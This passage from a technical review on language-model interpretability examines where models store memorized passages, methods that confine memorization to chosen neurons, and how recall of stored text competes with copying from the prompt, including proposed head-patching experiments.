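Huang and colleagues also inserted internal states from the model that had seen the passages into the copy that had not. They excluded about a quarter of the memorized tokens because the unexposed copy could already predict them. The unexposed copy produced the next memorized token in 85% of the remaining cases when given the exposed model's final residual vectors. It almost never produced four memorized tokens in a row, whichever layer the states came from.

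They then tested how much of the work the unexposed copy's own components could do. For a feed-forward block, they measured how often the copy produced the memorized token when it received the exposed model's input to that block (*p*_in), the exposed model's output from that block (*p*_out), or neither (*p*_none). The share of the effect that survives with the unexposed copy's own weights is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

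If the three rates were 40%, 60% and 10%, *R* would be 30/50, or 60%. Weights that had never learned the passage could then supply 60% of that block's effect.

*R* was above 50% for most attention and feed-forward blocks. It was only about 30% for the feed-forward blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks in layers 1 and 4, so these blocks are the most likely to hold information specific to the passages. Ordinary language processing seems to contribute to the effect even there, so removing these blocks would damage more than the memorized text.

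In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained only some of the weights on data that included the new passages. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, a model with frozen attention weights still memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a model with no frozen weights. At one in 50,000, training either the attention or the feed-forward weights alone was not enough. They conclude that memorization requires changes to the feed-forward blocks, while the model can largely reuse its existing attention. The comparison slightly favours the feed-forward blocks because they contain 35% of the model's weights, while attention contains 17%.

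If a model can reuse its existing attention in this way, removing a head may stop a recitation even if that head learned nothing from the passage, as with head A in the invented model.

### Setting neurons aside for memorization

Training can also determine where a network stores what it memorizes. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers, not language models. They gave random labels to 10% of the training images, so a network could learn an incorrect label only by memorizing that image. They found that this memorization often depends on a few neurons scattered across the network rather than on a single layer.

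They then developed example-tied dropout, which divides the neurons into a shared group and a memorization group. During training, each image can use all the shared neurons and a few memorization neurons assigned to it. If the shared neurons learn what many images have in common, the assigned ones can learn what is specific to one image. At test time, the researchers switch off the whole memorization group.

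The method worked on three image datasets, covering handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. Networks with ordinary dropout, which switches neurons off at random, still memorized the incorrect labels, as did networks with a similar number of active connections. So the separation came from consistently assigning neurons to images, not merely from using fewer neurons. But an incorrect label is a single piece of information, so the result may not apply to a long passage in which each word leads to the next.

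*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Each training sequence activates the same selection of "sink" neurons every time it is repeated. If each sequence activates a share *p* of the sink neurons, each neuron is active for a share *p* of all sequences. With 1,000 sink neurons, raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 lets a sequence use 500 neurons instead of 100, but other sequences then change each neuron five times as often.

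In tests on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, this method isolated memorization in models of several sizes. Without the sink neurons, the loss on repeated sequences was high, whereas a normally trained model had a loss near zero. The method stopped working well at high values of *p*, probably because training on other sequences overwrote the memories. It also became less effective when half of the repetitions activated the wrong neurons. That could be a serious problem with web text, where the same passage often appears in different documents and a program may not recognize it as a repetition.

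These methods show that a network can confine memorization to particular neurons if training makes it do so, but not that it does so otherwise. The normally trained networks in these comparisons memorized the same material without reserved neurons. A model with sink neurons would still be a useful test for other localization methods, because researchers would know which neurons hold each passage and, unlike in INJ, those neurons would have developed during training.

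Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, studied models that classify text and found that the layers involved in memorization also vary with the task. A memorized example in such a model is a text with an unusual label, which is closer to Maini and colleagues' images than to a recited paragraph, so inferring where passages are stored from a study of classification would be risky.

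### When passages become memorized

Eichin and colleagues, whose simulated training steps located much of the learning in the lower layers, also studied how memorization develops over time. They split the effect of any part of an update on a passage's loss into three factors:

$$I=-\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos(\Phi,u)$$

Here Φ and *u* are again the passage's gradient and the update. The first factor measures how sensitive the passage is to changes in the weights, the second is the size of the update, and the cosine measures how closely the directions of the gradient and the update agree. The loss on the passage falls when the cosine is positive and rises when it is negative.

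Suppose the first two factors are 2 and 0.1. If a passage's own update has a cosine of 0.35, the passage's loss falls by 0.07. If updates from other text have a cosine of −0.05, each raises the loss by 0.01, so seven of them undo one exposure. The model would then need to be trained on the passage repeatedly to retain it.

Eichin and colleagues found this pattern in passages that occur more than five times in the training data. In Pythia 1B, the cosine with the passage's own update was between 0.3 and 0.4 for most of training, compared with about 0.18 for passages that the model never memorized. But updates from other text pushed in the opposite direction, mainly in layers 0 to 3. These passages are therefore learned in the lower layers and are also most easily forgotten there.

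Memorized passages with five copies or fewer had a cosine of about 0.25 with their own updates and met little opposition from other text, which Eichin and colleagues think is why they need fewer repetitions. Selection could also explain this pattern, since a rare passage can be memorized at the end of training only if other text did not erase it. Some of these passages may also not be rare. Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repeating patterns, but the results of *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* suggest that templates and near-copies could still have reinforced them.

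Much of the memorization happened early. The loss on frequently repeated passages separated from that of the comparison groups by step 256, and the loss on rarer ones by step 1,000, both in the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, Pythia 1B correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, almost twice the share in the comparison groups.

The weights that mattered for recitation could also be identified early in training. Eichin and colleagues ranked the weights using measurements up to step 2,000, set the top 0.02% to zero in the finished model, and almost eliminated recitation of the sampled passages. When they used measurements from later in training, zeroing 0.002% was enough. They suggest that a shared mechanism for memorization forms early in a first-layer attention head. If so, the early ranking may identify weights that many recitations depend on, rather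 than the weights where the model later stores each passage.

Eichin and colleagues' results for the input embeddings show why gradient evidence needs caution. These weights, which turn each token into the model's first vector, received a large part of the estimated learning. But setting the highest-ranked ones to zero damaged the model's performance on ordinary text as well as memorized text. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the large estimates were a by-product of training and did not show where the memories were.

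The measurements also contained some information beyond the model's certainty. At step 10,000, a classifier that used only the loss was 84.4% accurate at predicting which of 128 passages Pythia 1B would end up memorizing. Adding the other measurements raised accuracy to 90.6%, a difference of about eight passages. For Pythia 6.9B, adding them raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%. The samples are small, but the larger gain in the larger model makes sense, because that model predicts unmemorized text better, so its loss is less informative.

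The calculation only approximates the original training. The published Pythia checkpoints don't include the optimizer's state, so Eichin and colleagues estimated one part of it and left out another, the momentum carried over from earlier updates. They acknowledge that this could bias the results.

### Planted and natural memories

A planted memory may differ from one that forms in ordinary training. INJ is the most artificial case, because it trains a few randomly chosen output vectors on one sentence until the model gives every word a probability near 1. Ordinary training can change every weight, and training on other text keeps changing them afterwards. A method could therefore find injected neurons well but fail to find the neurons that store a naturally memorized passage.

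Huang and colleagues' insertions are more realistic, but their experiments used smaller batches and shorter examples than the original training. One inserted passage made up 1/128 of a batch for the 160-million-parameter model but would have made up only 1/8,192 of an original Pythia batch, so each exposure influenced the update much more.

There is some evidence that the difference matters. Rupa and Andy's probe for naturally memorized text failed on the secret string they taught the model by fine-tuning, so a planted memory can evidently lack whatever signal the probe learned to detect.

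The best way to check whether results from injected memories hold for natural ones is to repeat the experiment on natural passages, as Chang and colleagues did with DEL. The mask methods again performed best. This is good evidence that those methods work on both kinds of memory, but it doesn't show that the model stores both in the same way. INJ also can't measure how many neurons a natural memory occupies, because the researchers set that number for the injected ones.

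Huang and colleagues repeated their patching experiment on 50 passages that Pythia-6.9B had memorized in its original training. As with the inserted passages, many later tokens did not depend on the opening, and those that did were sensitive to replacements in the middle layers. The most likely storage sites were in the lower layers. This also fits the gradient studies of naturally memorized paragraphs, although the agreement does not extend to particular neurons. Natural memories therefore seem likely to be distributed too.

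*Hubble* (2025) is a suite of models trained with controlled insertions. Researchers can use it to compare passages with known exposure without relying on a model's confidence to decide which ones it memorized. Where the models store the passages is still unknown, so *Hubble* can't replace INJ as a test of whether a method finds the right neurons. But Slonski's ranking needs a fairer comparison, and *Hubble* could provide one between inserted passages and similar text that the model never saw but predicts equally well.

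## How recall and copying interact

When a prompt already contains a passage the model has memorized, the model could get the next word from its weights or from the earlier copy. Slonski tested this with speeches Pythia 1B had memorized. He placed five copies of each speech before the speech itself, either exact or reworded with synonyms, and recorded the scores of his memorization and repetition probes.

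### Five copies of a memorized speech

The table shows the last-layer scores (0 to 100) and the loss, averaged over the first 20 usable tokens of each speech.

| Context of the memorized speech | Memorization score | Repetition score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| After five unmemorized speeches | 99.5 | not reported | 0.17 |
| In the middle of a random book | 89.9 | not reported | 0.66 |
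| After five reworded copies | 47.2 | 44.6 | 0.92 |
| After five exact copies | 40.8 | 100.0 | not reported |

Slonski describes a "tug-of-war" in which the model relies more on repetition than on memorization, though he can't be certain the two compete. The scores don't always move in opposite directions. With exact copies, the memorization score rises from 15.2 at layer 5 to 37.6 at layer 9, while the repetition score stays at 100. Individual speeches may also differ greatly from the averages, since some kept high memorization scores despite the copies.

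A bigger problem is that Slonski marked samples of repeated text as non-memorized when he chose his labelling neuron. This favours a neuron whose activation leaves the memorized range whenever text repeats, even if the model is also recalling that text. A probe trained on the neuron's labels could learn the same rule, and its score would then fall after five copies even if recall were as strong as before. The repetition probe could have the opposite bias if he marked memorized text as non-repeated, but he doesn't specify whether he did. A fairer probe would need training examples of repeated, memorized text labelled "memorized".

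The loss is better evidence because it doesn't depend on these labels. It rose from 0.15 to 0.92 with reworded copies, so the typical probability of the correct word fell from 86% to 40%. Slonski suggests that the copies cause the model to rely less on its memory. This is plausible, because a head that copies from a reworded speech will often promote the wrong word.

But the loss also reached 0.66 in the middle of a random book, where there was no copy of the speech, so context can evidently weaken recitation considerably without any copying. After five paraphrases of a speech, a sixth is also a reasonable prediction, so the model could become less confident in the original wording without any conflict between mechanisms.

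The length of the added text doesn't explain the result, since five unmemorized speeches barely changed the loss. Short answers seem to be easier to disrupt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models did not use their learned answers in over 60% of cases when the prompt included other text, even if it was irrelevant. A recited speech may be harder to disrupt because each correct word helps the model predict the next.

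### Stored facts against facts in the prompt

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied this kind of conflict more directly, using facts and intervening on attention heads. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, they gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. On 62,992 such prompts, Pythia-1.4B gave the false city 26% of the time and the true one 43% of the time. Models gave the true answer more often when they were larger and when the country appeared often in the training data.

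To find heads that favour one answer, Yu and colleagues compared how much each head contributes to the two logits:

$$\Delta_h=(u_{\text{prompt}}-u_{\text{stored}})^\top o_h$$

Here *o_h* is the output that head *h* adds to the residual stream, and the *u* vectors turn a residual vector into the logits of the two cities. If Δ is positive, the head favours the city in the prompt, and Yu and colleagues call it an in-context head. If Δ is negative, it favours the stored answer, and they call it a memory head.

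They then multiplied the value vectors of one memory head by −0.7. The false city appeared in 86% of the answers and the true one in only 4%, a very large effect for one of the model's 384 heads. However, a negative factor reverses the head's output, so the head now lowers the true answer's score. As with output vector editing, this can suppress an answer that other components still promote, so it doesn't show that the model needs the head to recall capitals.

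Increasing recall was much harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of true answers only from 43% to 50%, perhaps because feed-forward blocks store much of the information. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), which steers small models toward either copying or recall, also concludes that copying is easier to induce.

The name "memory head" is also too general, because this head mainly promotes geographical words. Rescaling it did not work on a collection of facts from many fields, and made both true and false answers rarer. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) finds that a head's role can reverse. Of the four heads that most favoured the context when a prompt simply substituted a false answer, two favoured memory when the false information was coherent. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the effects of several such interventions are not necessarily additive.

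In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers and heads where the recalled answer and the copied answer compete. They used 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and included only facts that the model completes correctly without the false sentence. GPT-2 Small followed the false sentence in 96% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B in about 70%.

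In GPT-2 Small, the logits of the true and false answers both rise through the layers at the position where the model makes its prediction. The false answer's logit exceeds the true answer's after the fifth layer, mostly because of the attention blocks. The true answer's logit therefore keeps rising while the model copies the false answer. Testing whether copying also weakens recall would require comparing the true answer's logit with and without the false sentence.

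Two heads in the last two layers account for about 70% of the total contribution against the false answer. They attend to the false answer, "Google", and lower its logit rather than retrieving the true answer, "Apple". Removing both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

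Weaker copying can lead a model to give the true answer even if recall is no stronger. This also fits Bajaj and colleagues' suggestion that some heads normally counteract copying.

These results concern single-word facts and may not carry over to recited passages, where each word depends on earlier ones. Recall and copying also don't conflict in Slonski's exact copies, because both lead to the same word. If heads like those in GPT-2 Small were active on those copies, they would lower the logit of the correct word.

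### Repeated documents and repeated word pairs

Recall and copying can also compete during training, because both use the model's limited capacity. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of which appeared only once. The rest came from a small sample repeated many times.

The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. When Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size. Far fewer or far more repeats did little harm. The researchers suggest that the model can't memorize text it sees only a few times, while very frequent text makes up so small a sample that memorizing it takes little capacity. In between, they suggest, the model can memorize the text, but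 doing so takes a lot of capacity.

A rough calculation shows why training would still favour it. Suppose that repeated text makes up 10% of the training tokens. Memorizing it reduces the loss on that text to zero, but raises the loss on all other text from 2.0 to 2.2. The average loss is then

$$0.9\times2.2+0.1\times0=1.98$$

This is slightly below 2.0, so the model improves on its training data while getting worse at new text.

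Training on repeated data harmed copying more than it harmed performance on new text. Hernandez and colleagues measured copying by the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times. With 3% repeated data and the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size trained on unique text, while their performance on new text matched that of a model at most 1.15 times smaller. The prefix-matching score, which measures attention much as the induction score does, corresponded to a model 1.47 times smaller on average. In a two-layer model, the probability of "ley" in "unDursleyish" was 68% after training on unique text but 0.4% after training with repeated data, even though "Dursley" had appeared earlier in the paragraph.

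Hernandez and colleagues controlled the training data, so there is good evidence that repetition caused the loss of copying. There is weaker evidence that it did so by damaging induction heads. The additional harm to prefix matching appeared only when the share of repeated data was fairly low, and closer study of a two-layer model did not establish whether its induction head was less active or other heads were interfering. The *Harry Potter* test is also imperfect because a model may have partly memorized such a famous paragraph in training, a problem that prefix matching avoids by using random tokens.

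Hernandez and colleagues repeated the same text across training, which allows a model to store it. Induction heads are useful when something repeats within a single text, so the results need not conflict with the idea that models learn to copy from repetitive text.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied that kind of repetition. They generated text from the word-pair statistics of natural English and trained 60 models on different versions of it, each with two layers and 50 million parameters. They varied how often a token A returned after an earlier pair A B (its frequency, *f*), and how often B then followed again (its reliability, *r*). Induction heads formed roughly when reliability was above

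$$r=0.156\,f^{-0.378}$$

The reliability required for induction heads to form is about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. Models apparently learn to copy only when earlier text reliably predicts what comes next. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) similarly finds that two-layer models form induction heads when texts contain consistent pairs such as "Avada Kedavra".

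If copying helps predict the training data, a model may learn to copy even when the usual mechanism is unavailable. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) penalized the attention pattern of induction heads during training, and the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position.

Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on natural text and estimated when induction heads appear:

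$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

*U* is the number of training steps, *B* the number of sequences per batch, and *C* the length of each sequence in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about 390 steps. Eichin and colleagues saw memorized passages separate from other text at about the same point, so copying and memorization could well compete for capacity from early in training.

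### Patching the copying heads

No published study appears to have tested directly whether copying suppresses the recall of a passage. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo repeats training passages and new passages equally well. This shows that copying doesn't require memory, but not whether memory is also active when the model copies a passage it has memorized.

A direct test would use a memorized speech and a similar unmemorized one, each placed after either an exact copy of itself or an unrelated speech of the same length. In the runs with a copy, researchers would replace the output of the copying heads with their output from the matching runs with the unrelated speech. If this blocks copying, the loss on the unmemorized speech should rise to its level without a copy. A low loss on the memorized speech would then show that the model can still recall it.

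The loss alone would not show whether recall was active all along or resumed only after the patch. Researchers could identify the feed-forward blocks that promote the correct words when the prompt contains no copy, then measure those blocks' contribution with the copying heads intact and with them patched. If their contribution stays the same, recall and copying run in parallel, but if it rises after the patch, copying had been suppressing recall.

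In Bajaj and colleagues' experiments, removing a single induction head had little effect, and the difference between removing induction heads and removing random heads became visible at about ten heads. Researchers should choose heads by their effect on copying as well as by their attention patterns, since a model can copy in unusual ways, and should identify them using prompts that contain a copied passage. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found heads in Pythia-1.4B that contribute to both prompted and spontaneous repetition, but also one that is strongly active only in prompted repetition.

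Godey and Artzi trained models with a separate copying component, which might make the experiment easier. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models have 4 induction heads, as measured on a 128-token test, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Researchers could switch off the copying component and patch the few remaining induction heads, but the result might not apply to models without such a component.

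Another version would change one word in the earlier copy, for example by writing "Four score and eight years ago". Copying would then favour "eight" and recall would favour "seven", so one could trace each head's contribution, as Ortu and colleagues did for facts.

In the closest existing result, Feucht and colleagues found that a model paraphrased text when they ablated its token induction heads. Repeating the ablation on memorized and unmemorized passages separately would show whether recall can preserve the original wording without those heads.
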